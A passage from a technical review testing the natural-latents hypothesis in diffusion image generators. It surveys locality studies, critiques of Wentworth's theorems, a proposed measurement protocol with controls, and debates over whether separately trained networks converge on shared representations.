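This is strong evidence that these convolutional networks generate images by largely local steps, but weaker evidence about independence in the finished images. Two pixels with separate patches don't affect each other within one step, but information can travel further over many steps, and the early patches are large. Kamb and Ganguli compared individual images and didn't measure what two regions share, before or after fixing a latent.

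### What attention changes

Most larger generators also have attention layers, which let every position use information from every other position. Kamb and Ganguli tested the unchanged local rule on a network with attention that another researcher had trained on CIFAR10. Over 100 images, the median r² fell to about 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the rule that only reproduces training images. Most commonly, the network's output resembled the local mosaic but contained a coherent object, often with a smoother background.

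In slides for a July 2025 talk, Kamb and Ganguli show an image, generated by a network with attention, of a recognisable dog with three eyes. The eyes line up with features in the local rule's output. One reading is that the network coordinated the parts well enough to make the whole image a dog, but not well enough to get the number of eyes right.

A large enough piece of the picture can show that the animal is a dog, so the species is a candidate for the redundancy that natural latents require. But a patch around one eye looks the same whether the dog has two eyes or three, so the number of eyes can be determined only from the patches together. The three-eyed dog is therefore not a counterexample to the hypothesis. It is also a single picture chosen for a talk, so it doesn't show how often attention fails in this way.

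### Whether locality comes from the data

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that the models' locality comes mainly from the training data. They point out that networks without a built-in preference for nearby pixels also generate new images, and that the standard convolutional U-Net can usually draw on the whole image. The source of locality matters because if a network were local only by design, its images would be poor evidence about dependence in the world.

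Their comparison is the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that only multiplies and adds pixel values. It finds the principal components of the training images and multiplies each one by

λ² / (λ² + σ²)

where λ² is the component's variance in the data and σ² is the variance of the noise. The filter has no preference for nearby pixels, so any locality in it comes from the correlations between pixels.

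Lukoianov and colleagues found that trained networks depended on much the same pixels as this filter. On CIFAR10, each predicted pixel depended mainly on its neighbourhood. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of centred photographs of faces, dependence reached further, and a pixel in one eye could depend on the other eye. The researchers also edited the training images too slightly for a viewer to notice. Networks trained on the edited images depended on distant pixels in whatever pattern the researchers had chosen. That experiment is the best evidence for their view because it changes the data but not the architecture.

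The two accounts are partly compatible. The design of Kamb and Ganguli's smaller convolutional network limited each predicted pixel to depending on a window of at most 17 by 17 pixels in a 32 by 32 image. Their U-Net had no such limit, and on faces a version of the local rule that tracked position predicted the U-Net's output better.

The result is encouraging for a mediation test because it suggests that generators learn how far dependence reaches in their training images. But a network's dependence on a distant pixel does not measure how much two regions share. Suppose two pixels, one in each eye, each have a variance of 1 across a collection of faces, and their correlation is 0.8. The Wiener filter predicts the first pixel from noisy versions of both, with these weights.

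| Variance of the noise | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on the pixel in the other eye |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.973 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.238 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.066 |

The correlation between the clean pixels is 0.8 in every row. At low noise the filter hardly uses the other eye, because the pixel is already clear. A denoiser can therefore use only nearby pixels late in generation even if distant regions depend strongly on each other. The filter also responds only to correlations, so it can't detect a shared variance like the one in Gaussian scale mixtures.

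### When the ring is enough

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, measured dependence in bits, using the conditional mutual information between a pixel and the far pixels given a ring. They prove that this quantity limits the harm done by denoising locally. If someone adds noise to patch A and then restores it using only A and the ring B, the restored distribution P̂ differs from the original P by at most

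TV(P, P̂)² ≤ I(A; C | B)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P̂ give to any event, and the information is in nats.

They estimated the information for the centre pixel of MNIST digits at many noise levels, from t = 0 for clean images to t = 1 for pure noise. The information was small at both ends, even for narrow rings, and peaked at about t = 0.3 to 0.4. Results were similar for pixels away from the centre and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The mutual information between two single pixels has no such peak, because independent noise can only reduce it.

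They then generated digits with two kinds of denoiser, a global one that used the whole image and a local one limited to a ring three pixels wide. Local denoisers alone produced no recognisable digits. Using the global denoiser from t = 0.2 to t = 0.5 and local ones at all other times produced digits that looked as good as those from the global denoiser throughout. With local denoisers in that interval and the global one at all other times, many digits were unrecognisable. Generation therefore needs distant information mainly within a limited period.

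The experiment tests the ring, not a few numbers. Its low value for clean images is also easy to misread. Neighbouring pixels almost determine the centre pixel of a clean digit, which leaves hardly anything for the far pixels to add:

I(A; C | B) ≤ H(A | B)

Two large, distant regions of the same digit could still share a lot of information. Another weakness is that Hu and colleagues calculated their estimates by subtracting one result of the neural estimator MINE from another. Both results are lower bounds, and the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound. The generated digits don't depend on MINE, so they make the peak more credible, but not its exact height.

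### Whether a description explains the dependence

The peak in the noisy two-colour picture has a simple cause, since distant pixels help only by revealing the colour. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, propose a similar explanation for real images. They suppose that a label S, such as the kind of animal, accounts for at least a fraction α of the dependence that remains given the ring:

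I(A; C | B, S) ≤ (1 − α) I(A; C | B)

If α is 1, the patch is independent of the far pixels given the ring and the label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some label always achieves this, because a label could specify the entire image. As with a copy of a region, the claim means little unless the label is small. They also note that a label recording a count or a match could increase the dependence.

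From this assumption they prove that local denoising fails only while an image is settling on its class. In the proof, the part of the dependence that the label explains can't exceed either the label information in the whole noisy image or the label information still missing from the ring. The information in the whole image is close to zero before the class begins to emerge, and the information missing from the ring is close to zero once the ring alone reveals the class.

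Their experiment used Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model with attention. At each of 30 steps, they ran the network once normally and once with each image position limited to a neighbourhood of 15 by 15 positions. The difference between the two predictions shows how much the model relies on distant parts of the image. They measured this difference with a description of the scene and with an empty prompt, using 64 scenes, three lengths of description and three random starts for each.

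| Length of description | Reduction in the difference between local and global predictions |
|---|---|
| 5 words | 20.7% |
| 15–17 words | 23.4% |
| 35–39 words | 24.4% |

Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to a mediation test in a large generator, because it supplies a short summary and checks whether distant pixels then matter less. The summary reduces the difference, but more than three-quarters of it remains, and descriptions seven times as long do hardly better than five-word ones. Either the descriptions leave out most of what distant regions share, or the measure responds to something else.

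Liu and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't directly establish their inequality. They do prove a link between the conditional mutual information and the gap Δ between ideal local and global denoisers. For a patch with d numbers and noise level t, it is

Δ⁴ ≤ [4d(d + 3) / t⁴] · I(A; C | B)

A large gap therefore means that the patch and the far pixels must share information given the ring, but they could still share a lot when the gap is small. A description could shrink the gap without reducing the information by the same fraction. Restricting a network's attention only after training also doesn't produce the ideal local denoiser. The restricted network kept all its connections to the text, which may have let information pass between distant positions.

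A second experiment bears on redundancy. Liu and colleagues added noise to photographs from 100 classes, had a diffusion model restore them, and checked whether a classifier still gave similar outputs for the original and restored versions. As the noise increased, the similarity collapsed first for 64-by-64-pixel crops, then for 128-by-128 crops, and last for the full 256-by-256 image. Larger regions therefore reveal the class through more noise. But a classifier had selected crops that showed the class well, so the result doesn't show that an arbitrary region reveals it.

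### Enforcing local conditions in CLEVR

In text-to-image models, the prompt is an obvious candidate for a latent. One controlled experiment changed how conditions like the prompt affect different parts of a picture. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained models on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes containing simple objects, and gave them object locations as conditions. The training scenes had few objects, and Bradley then had the models generate scenes with more.

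The theory behind the experiment concerns pictures that split into separate parts once the conditions c₁, …, cₖ are known:

p(x | c₁, …, cₖ) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | c₁) · … · p(xₖ | cₖ)

Here xⱼ is the group of pixels that condition cⱼ controls, and x₀ contains the remaining pixels. The formula means that the groups are independent given the list of conditions, which is mediation. Bradley proves that the formula holds exactly when the best denoising prediction for each pixel depends only on the pixels in its own group and on that group's condition. Bradley calls this a local conditional score.

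Three models had the same basic architecture but received the object locations in different forms. The first received a grid marking every object, the second a grid marking only one object chosen at random, and the third a list of all the locations in random order. Bradley then rebuilt the second and third models so that each pixel's prediction could depend only on nearby pixels and nearby conditions. For each model, the table gives the number of objects up to which it succeeded at least sometimes, as judged by an automatic classifier.

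| Objects in training scenes | Grid, all objects | Grid, one object | List, all objects | Grid, one object, with locality enforced | List, all objects, with locality enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Not tested |
| 1–3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–5 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 | Not tested |

The first model learned to use mostly nearby conditions without any such restriction, and it generalised to seven objects after training on at most three. The other two relied on distant conditions or ignored nearby ones, and failed to generalise. Enforcing locality restored generalisation, which is better evidence of a causal link between the two than the correlation alone.

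The experiment is limited evidence for natural latents. The rebuilt models have local conditions by design, so their locality isn't a discovery about images. The list of locations also fails redundancy, because the other objects' locations can't be inferred from the area around one object. If the objects' positions are nearly independent, distant regions share little information for a latent to explain. The experiment shows that treating parts separately helps a model combine them in new ways, but it doesn't show that a few facts connect those parts.

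Bradley also examined SDXL, a large text-to-image model, using a prompt for three different animals, each in its own part of the picture. Each pixel's prediction depended mainly on nearby pixels, especially at low noise. But each word in the prompt influenced different positions nearly equally, and the model rarely put all three animals in the right places.

Bradley then looked for separation in the network's internal activations instead of in pixels. Concepts of the same type, such as two animals, changed the activations in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.41 to 0.47. For concepts of different types, such as an animal and an art style, the average was 0.27 to 0.33. This fits partial separation, but the theory requires a similarity of zero between any two separate concepts, and even zero would not be sufficient.

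### Coherence over longer distances takes more data

A generator also has to learn long-range dependence before researchers can measure it in the generator's output. Favero and colleagues studied this learning process in *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models Are Trained* (2025), using artificial data from a hierarchical grammar. A symbol at the top expands into a few lower symbols, each of those expands again, and the symbols at the bottom level represent pixels or words.

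Favero and colleagues found that diffusion models learn the rules from the bottom up. A network can group small pieces that occur in similar surroundings, then use these groups to find larger ones. Higher rules connect more distant parts and take more examples to learn, so a model trained on a moderate amount of data produces samples that are coherent over short distances but not as a whole. The researchers found the same trend in models of real text and images, where coherence extended further with more training time or more data.

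The grammar guarantees a small mediator. Suppose each half of a sample has eight possible symbols, and the top-level rules allow 16 of the 64 possible pairs, with every symbol appearing in two pairs on each side. If the pairs are equally likely and each half reveals its own symbol, the halves share 2 bits of information. The chosen pair mediates between them and has only 4 bits of entropy, however many pixels are generated from it. The pair is not perfectly redundant, because one half leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the other half's symbol.

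The artificial data show how a network could learn long-range dependence that passes through a few high-level variables, but the researchers built this structure in, so the data can't show that photographs have it. The results on real images show that coherence grows with training, but not how many variables are needed to explain it.

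## What a careful test requires

Critics have found weaknesses in the theory and in the early experiments, which Chan, Lang and Jenner listed most fully in their 2023 review of Wentworth's programme. The 2025 theorems repair some of these weaknesses, and a test in an image generator would have to deal with the rest.

### What the 2023 critique found missing

Chan, Lang and Jenner accepted that the world has good short summaries at large distances, but objected to using the theorems of the time as evidence for this. The Telephone Theorem, for example, also applies to a chain of messages that preserves everything, so it can't show that the surviving summary is short. Wentworth, who had called the claim about short summaries "basically proven", conceded in reply that he had been overexcited.

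They also pointed out that the theorems dealt with infinite distances, whereas everyday concepts apply over limited ones. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before that information could reach another galaxy. Several claims about redundant information also had only sketches of proofs. Wentworth and Lorell answer both points with theorems that have full proofs, apply to as few as two regions and state the errors in bits.

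A natural latent may not exist, and one that does can be as large as a whole region. No theorem shows that training leads a network to natural latents, although Wentworth and Lorell suggest why a network might find them useful. A later reviewer of the critique added that a theory of convergence has to consider which abstractions a mind can learn from a realistic amount of data and computation.

Chan, Lang and Jenner showed that redundant information depends on how an observer divides a system into variables, an objection the 2025 theorems avoid by assumption. Suppose two particles on a line are always either both to the left of zero or both to the right. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the two positions share at least 1 bit. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The centre of mass still reveals the side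 but the distance doesn't, so the two new variables may share no information.

Wentworth replied that physical locality gives a strong reason to prefer variables that each describe one place. The critics remained sceptical, because the centre of mass is a reasonable way to describe many particles. Theorem 2 requires both observers to use the same regions. Pixels give images an obvious division into places, but the researcher still chooses the size and position of the patches, and this choice could change the result.

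The theorems also allow a translation between two latents that nobody could compute in practice. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a cryptographic one-way permutation, which turns each message into its own scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble. *The Plan* lists the question of which representations are natural among the next problems to solve.

Chan, Lang and Jenner were also worried that there had been no major experiments nearly two years after Wentworth announced the project, and they sketched one using MNIST digits. A researcher would first train a model that gives every picture a probability. A second network would compute a latent from each picture, and this latent would start as a copy of the picture. Training would then reduce the latent's entropy while keeping each pixel nearly independent of the others given the latent. They hoped the trained latent would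 record the digit and the style of handwriting, or only the style if every picture showed the same digit.

They listed several problems with their own proposal. The training objective needs a separate term for each of the 784 pixels, and the model may give a high probability to pictures that don't look like digits. No single pixel reveals the digit, so the latent would fail the later redundancy condition unless the researcher used larger regions. Wentworth liked the proposal but answered that he ran experiments to find the right theory quickly and had little interest in producing defensible results.

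One reader of the review pointed out that the hypothesis concerns most minds, not all, so a supporter can dismiss any two systems that disagree as an exception. This problem affects every such experiment, but a researcher can avoid it by deciding in advance which results would count against the hypothesis.

### The protocol

The protocol below is for a generator of 256 by 256 pixel images whose design does not guarantee mediation. Other numbers would work, provided the researcher fixes them before looking at the test images.

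1. Choose the regions and distances. Use patches 64 pixels wide, with gaps of 0, 32, 64 and 128 pixels between them. Patches 128 pixels apart always touch opposite edges of the picture, where there is often more background, so place some of the closer pairs along the edges too. Otherwise an effect of position could look like an effect of distance.

2. Choose the sizes of the latent. Try 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 numbers per image, each rounded to four levels, which allows between 2 and 64 bits. A latent can't remove more shared information than it contains, because I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≥ I(X₁; X₂) − H(Λ).

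3. Divide the images into three sets, one for finding latents, one for adjusting the methods and one for the final test. If the generator uses text prompts, keep all images from one prompt in the same set.

4. Find latents in the first set by at least two methods, for example by predicting distant pixels and by combining features from a sparse autoencoder. Then fix the function that computes each latent from an image or from the generator's internal variables.

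5. On the test set, measure how much information the regions share before and after conditioning on the latent, using the same estimator both times.

6. Train a decoder to predict the latent from each region alone, and report the result for the worst region.

7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for every gap and every size. The 24 combinations would produce about one false alarm at the usual 5% rate, so name one combination in advance as the main test.

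8. Compare the main test with thresholds set in advance. Mediation might require the latent to remove at least 90% of the shared information, and redundancy might require every region to leave at most 10% of the latent's entropy unresolved. If the margin of error includes the threshold, call the result undecided.

9. Repeat the whole procedure with a separately trained generator, and test whether the two latents agree.

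The separate test set matters because a search through thousands of features will produce apparent successes by chance. If none of SDXL Turbo's 5,120 composition features had anything to do with the brightness of a distant patch, the best of them would still typically have a correlation of about 0.12 with it in a set of 1,000 images. On new images, the same feature's correlation would be close to zero.

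Varying the distance between patches shows whether the latent accounts for the right part of the dependence. Suppose two patches share 4 bits about the scene at any distance. They also share information about edges and textures, which is 8 bits when the patches touch and halves with every further 16 pixels. If a latent records only the facts about the scene, the results will be as follows.

| Gap in pixels | Bits shared before fixing the latent | Bits shared afterwards | Share that the latent explains |
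|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 33% |
| 32 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| 64 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 89% |
| 128 | 4.03 | 0.03 | 99% |

The same latent fails a 90% threshold at the first three gaps and passes at the last. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, so the failures at short distances don't count against it. Evidence against it would be a large amount of shared information at 128 pixels that no latent of up to 64 bits can remove.

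The thresholds also determine what Theorem 1 guarantees about other minds. Suppose two regions share 20 bits, and a latent computed from them only just meets both 10% thresholds. Its mediation error is then 2 bits, its entropy is 22.5 bits, and each region leaves 2.25 bits of the latent unresolved. Another latent with the same mediation error could leave up to 2 + 2.25 + 2.25 = 6.5 bits of the first unknown, so the theorem guarantees only that the second latent contains at least about 71% of the information in the first. With 1% thresholds, the guarantee rises to 97%.

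Requiring every region to reveal the latent may be too strict for objects that fill only part of the picture. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe a result they heard from Wentworth that suggests a less strict measure. The researcher divides the picture into patches and removes them one at a time, always taking the patch whose removal loses the most information about the latent. The losses can't add up to more than the latent's entropy, so with 16 patches and a latent of 4 bits, at least one removal must lose 0.25 bits or less. Since this is true of any latent, a single small loss isn't evidence of redundancy, but a long run of small losses while most of the information remains would be.

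### Controls

The researcher should first run the protocol on synthetic scenes whose latents are known. In one set, the palette, light and material could have 16 equally likely combinations that affect every part of the picture, while all other detail varies independently from place to place. In a generator trained on these scenes, the method should find a latent of about 4 bits that passes both tests. A second set could use the earlier picture of 256 rows, each entirely red or entirely blue. There the largest latent, with 64 bits, can remove at most a quarter of what the two sides share, so a reported success would mean the measurements are wrong.

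Synthetic scenes also help set the thresholds. In the earlier brightness example, the rounded true brightness would fail the 10% threshold badly, even though brightness is all the regions have in common. For continuous facts, the researcher should therefore use the stochastic redundancy error and judge it against the lowest error that a known latent achieves in comparable synthetic scenes.

Comparing the candidate latent with random directions shows whether the search achieved anything. The random directions should match the candidate in number and entropy, since a latent with more bits can remove more shared information. If 512 directions have equal variance, 20 chosen at random contain only about 4% of the total, so a good candidate should easily beat them. If it doesn't, the regions may have had little in common, or the estimator may be too insensitive to detect what they share.

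Principal components are harder to beat because they capture as much variance as possible. If they do as well as the candidate, the result for the hypothesis doesn't change, but the more elaborate search for the candidate was unnecessary. The candidate should do better when the strongest sources of variation are local, because principal components would include those first.

Two kinds of shuffling can test the estimator. Pairing the left patch of one image with the right patch of another should reduce the shared information to zero. Pairing each image with another image's latent should leave the shared information unchanged, because the wrong latent can't explain any of it. If a shuffled latent seems to explain the dependence, the estimator is faulty.

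Real photographs are necessary because the generator may have simplified the world. The researcher can first compare how shared information falls with distance in photographs and in generated images. A network trained on generated images can then estimate the latent from photographs. Its errors would leave some dependence unexplained, so the researcher should also run it on new generated images. If the latent explains 90% of the shared information in generated images and 50% in photographs, the generator has probably left out something that distant parts of photographs have in common. The network could also be less accurate on photographs, which the researcher can check by labelling a few hundred by hand.

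### Agreement between separately trained generators

Two generators don't have a common set of inputs, so the same random numbers might produce a bicycle in one and a cat in the other. To compare their latents, a researcher has to read both from the same images, including photographs and images from each generator. The researcher then trains one network to predict the second latent from the first, and another to do the reverse. Each network's log loss on new images gives an upper bound on how much uncertainty remains about one latent when the other is known.

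Agreement between networks can be stronger or weaker. In *Universality*, Yao and Feucht (2024) distinguish studies of "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same pattern in different networks, from studies that test only whether two networks represent the same things as similar. Predicting one latent from another is a test of intermediate strength, because it allows different coordinates but requires the same information. Model stitching, which connects part of one network to part of another, is stricter. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) recommends it for checking whether two latent spaces are interchangeable. With image generators, a researcher could translate the first generator's latent into the second's latent space, have the second generator complete the picture, and check whether distant regions show the right colour and light.

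Two latents can predict each other well without being natural, because both may contain the same surplus information. For example, if both generators store a copy of the left region, their latents mediate perfectly and predict each other perfectly, but neither is natural. The toy bicycle from the first section, whose patches share colour and light but not grain, shows the possible cases.

| Latent in the first generator | Latent in the second generator | Bits of the first latent that the second leaves unknown | Bits of the first latent that the right patch leaves unknown | Bits the patches share once the first latent is fixed |
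|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and light | Colour and light | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour, light and left grain | Colour, light and left grain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour, light and left grain | Colour, light and right grain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour | Colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Agreement is perfect in three of the four rows, but only the first latent is natural. In the third row the two latents differ even though both mediate, which is consistent with the theorem because neither is redundant. They share the colour and the light, which together are the natural latent.

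A researcher can remove most of the surplus by reading the first generator's latent from the left region and the second generator's latent from the right. Grain in the left region can't help predict anything found only in the right. If the two readings still predict each other, both latents carry information that the two regions share. This doesn't establish mediation, because latents that captured only colour would also pass.

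### Whether networks converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and even the type of data. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), their main finding was that networks' representations become more similar as the networks get better at their tasks. Wentworth and Lorell cite the 2024 work as evidence of convergence between AI systems.

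The evidence came mainly from neighbour overlap. For each image or text, a researcher lists the most similar items according to each of two networks and counts how many appear in both lists. Other measures compare all the similarities at once. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, is HSIC, the kernel measure from the earlier section, rescaled so that identical representations score 1.

The size of a network can inflate such scores. Suppose two networks represent 1,000 images with unrelated random numbers, and each uses d numbers per image. The standard linear form of CKA is then about d/(d + 1,000), which is 0.09 when d is 100 and 0.8 when d is 4,000. Larger networks would therefore seem to converge even if they had learned nothing.

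Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores that the same networks get when the items are shuffled so that they no longer match. After the correction, most of the convergence on global measures disappeared, but neighbour overlap remained clearly above chance, even between networks for different types of data. The networks placed many of the same items near each other, but the distances between those items differed. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

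Later papers dispute how to interpret this result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that still showed convergence after the correction differ from the others in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast may not be between local and global structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) traces the loss of global convergence to a detail of the method. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and report the highest score, and correcting that maximum can remove the trend in CKA. On this account, global convergence is still an open question. The paper also examines thousands of separately trained small models and concludes that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably.

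Architecture is another possible cause of agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. A comparison of two image generators should therefore use different architectures and include untrained copies.

This is fairly good evidence that trained networks come to represent the same things as similar. It is much weaker evidence about natural latents, because the measures compare representations of whole images or texts. Two networks could have matching neighbours because both record the same local texture, just as both generators recorded the left grain in the table above. They could also share a natural latent but score badly because each stores different additional details.

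There is also disagreement about what the networks converge on. An essay posted on alignment forums in February 2026 accepts that they converge but argues that this should be expected of networks trained on human data. People choose what to photograph and how to frame it, and cameras record the light that human eyes can see. Pooling more datasets would widen coverage without removing these choices. The essay suggests that a network trained only on cosmological or protein data might learn concepts with no human counterpart.

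The essay also questions the standard example of a gas. Physicists have to decide how to group the microscopic states of a gas before they can describe its entropy, so in the author's view the physics alone does not determine the natural description. This objection is close to Chan, Lang and Jenner's about the choice of variables. It weakens the step from a theorem about agreed regions to a claim about all minds, but it doesn't affect the theorem itself, whose mathematics the essay accepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) interprets the Platonic hypothesis more modestly, as the claim that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations.

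An experiment could address part of this dispute by training one image generator on ordinary photographs and another on pictures from cameras that shoot at fixed times, without anyone choosing the subject. If the two generators' latents agreed on both kinds of image, that would be evidence that human framing is not the cause of the agreement. The cameras would still record visible light at a human scale, so the experiment couldn't show that the result holds for every possible observer.

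### The same image from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared very small networks that each draw a single picture, and found that networks with identical output had very different internal structures. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network at every pixel produces the whole picture. Each internal neuron also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can display those values as a picture too.

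Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolved without a fixed target, and they converted it into an ordinary layered network without changing its calculations. They trained the other to reproduce the skull using gradient descent, the standard training method. The neurons of the evolved network built the picture from a few regular parts. In the trained network, the same regularity was split among several disconnected pieces, and unrelated parts of the picture influenced each other. They call this a fractured entangled representation. When they gradually changed individual weights, less fractured networks were far better at varying one underlying concept at a time.

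The study doesn't contradict Theorem 2. Each network always draws the same picture, so its regions have zero entropy and share no information. The only natural latent is a constant, on which the two networks trivially agree. Kumar and colleagues prefer to treat the picture as a map of everything the network can do, with each pixel as a separate output. Even on that view, the theorem concerns the information in a latent, not how a network arranges it, so two networks can contain the same information even if one arranges it tidily and the other in a fractured form.

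The result limits the theorem's practical use. Suppose a generator stores a bicycle's colour in one neuron for outdoor scenes and in another for indoor scenes, and each neuron is zero when it isn't in use. Red is +1 and blue is −1, each colour and each setting is equally likely, and two distant patches show only the colour. The candidates compare as follows.

| Candidate latent | Bits the patches still share | Bits of the latent that one patch leaves unknown |
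|---|---|---|
| Outdoor neuron | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both neurons | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two neurons | 0 | 0 |

The outdoor neuron fails both tests. The pair of neurons passes the mediation test but fails the other, because it also encodes whether the scene is indoors, which the patches don't show. Only the sum of the two neurons is a natural latent, so a search through individual features would find none, while a search that could combine features would find one. Fracture in a generator would therefore be a reason to try more flexible methods before counting a failed search against the hypothesis.

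Kumar and colleagues also use "redundant" in a different sense, to mean that a network has several copies of one mechanism. The redundancy condition instead requires that one fact can be inferred from several regions of an image. A generator could have many copies of the mechanism for drawing hair and still produce images in which the hair colour can't be inferred from any distant region. Theirs is a position paper, and they don't claim that all networks trained by gradient descent are fractured. It is unknown how much of this disorder a large image generator contains.

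### What each outcome would mean

In the table below, a pass for mediation or redundancy means the latents from both generators pass. Agreement means each latent predicts the other well on the same images. The table applies only if the estimators passed the shuffling tests and neither generator's design guaranteed a pass.

| Mediation | Redundancy | Agreement | The hypothesis | The method of finding latents | The generators |
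|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Good support for short summaries in these images, and some for convergence between these generators | It works on this kind of image | Both have learned the same shared facts, which photographs should confirm |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Support for short summaries but not for convergence | The map between the latents may be too simple | They may make different predictions about the regions |
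| Pass | Fail | Pass | Little support, and evidence against it if no smaller latent mediates | It kept surplus detail, so repeat with a stricter size limit | They keep the same detail, perhaps because of similar data or design |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | No support, because a copy of a region would do as well | It kept surplus detail, so repeat with a stricter size limit | Each may keep different local detail |
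| Fail | Pass | Pass | Partial support, but evidence against short summaries if larger latents leave the same gap | It missed some shared facts or read them inaccurately | Both represent some of the same shared facts |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | Little evidence either way | It may have found colour in one generator and light in the other | Both may still represent all the shared facts |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | No support | It found a local or noisy feature that both generators have | Similar data or design may explain the agreement |
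| Fail | Fail | Fail | Evidence against it for these images, if the methods succeeded on comparable synthetic scenes | It probably failed if it also failed on synthetic scenes | They may lack a short summary that photographs have |
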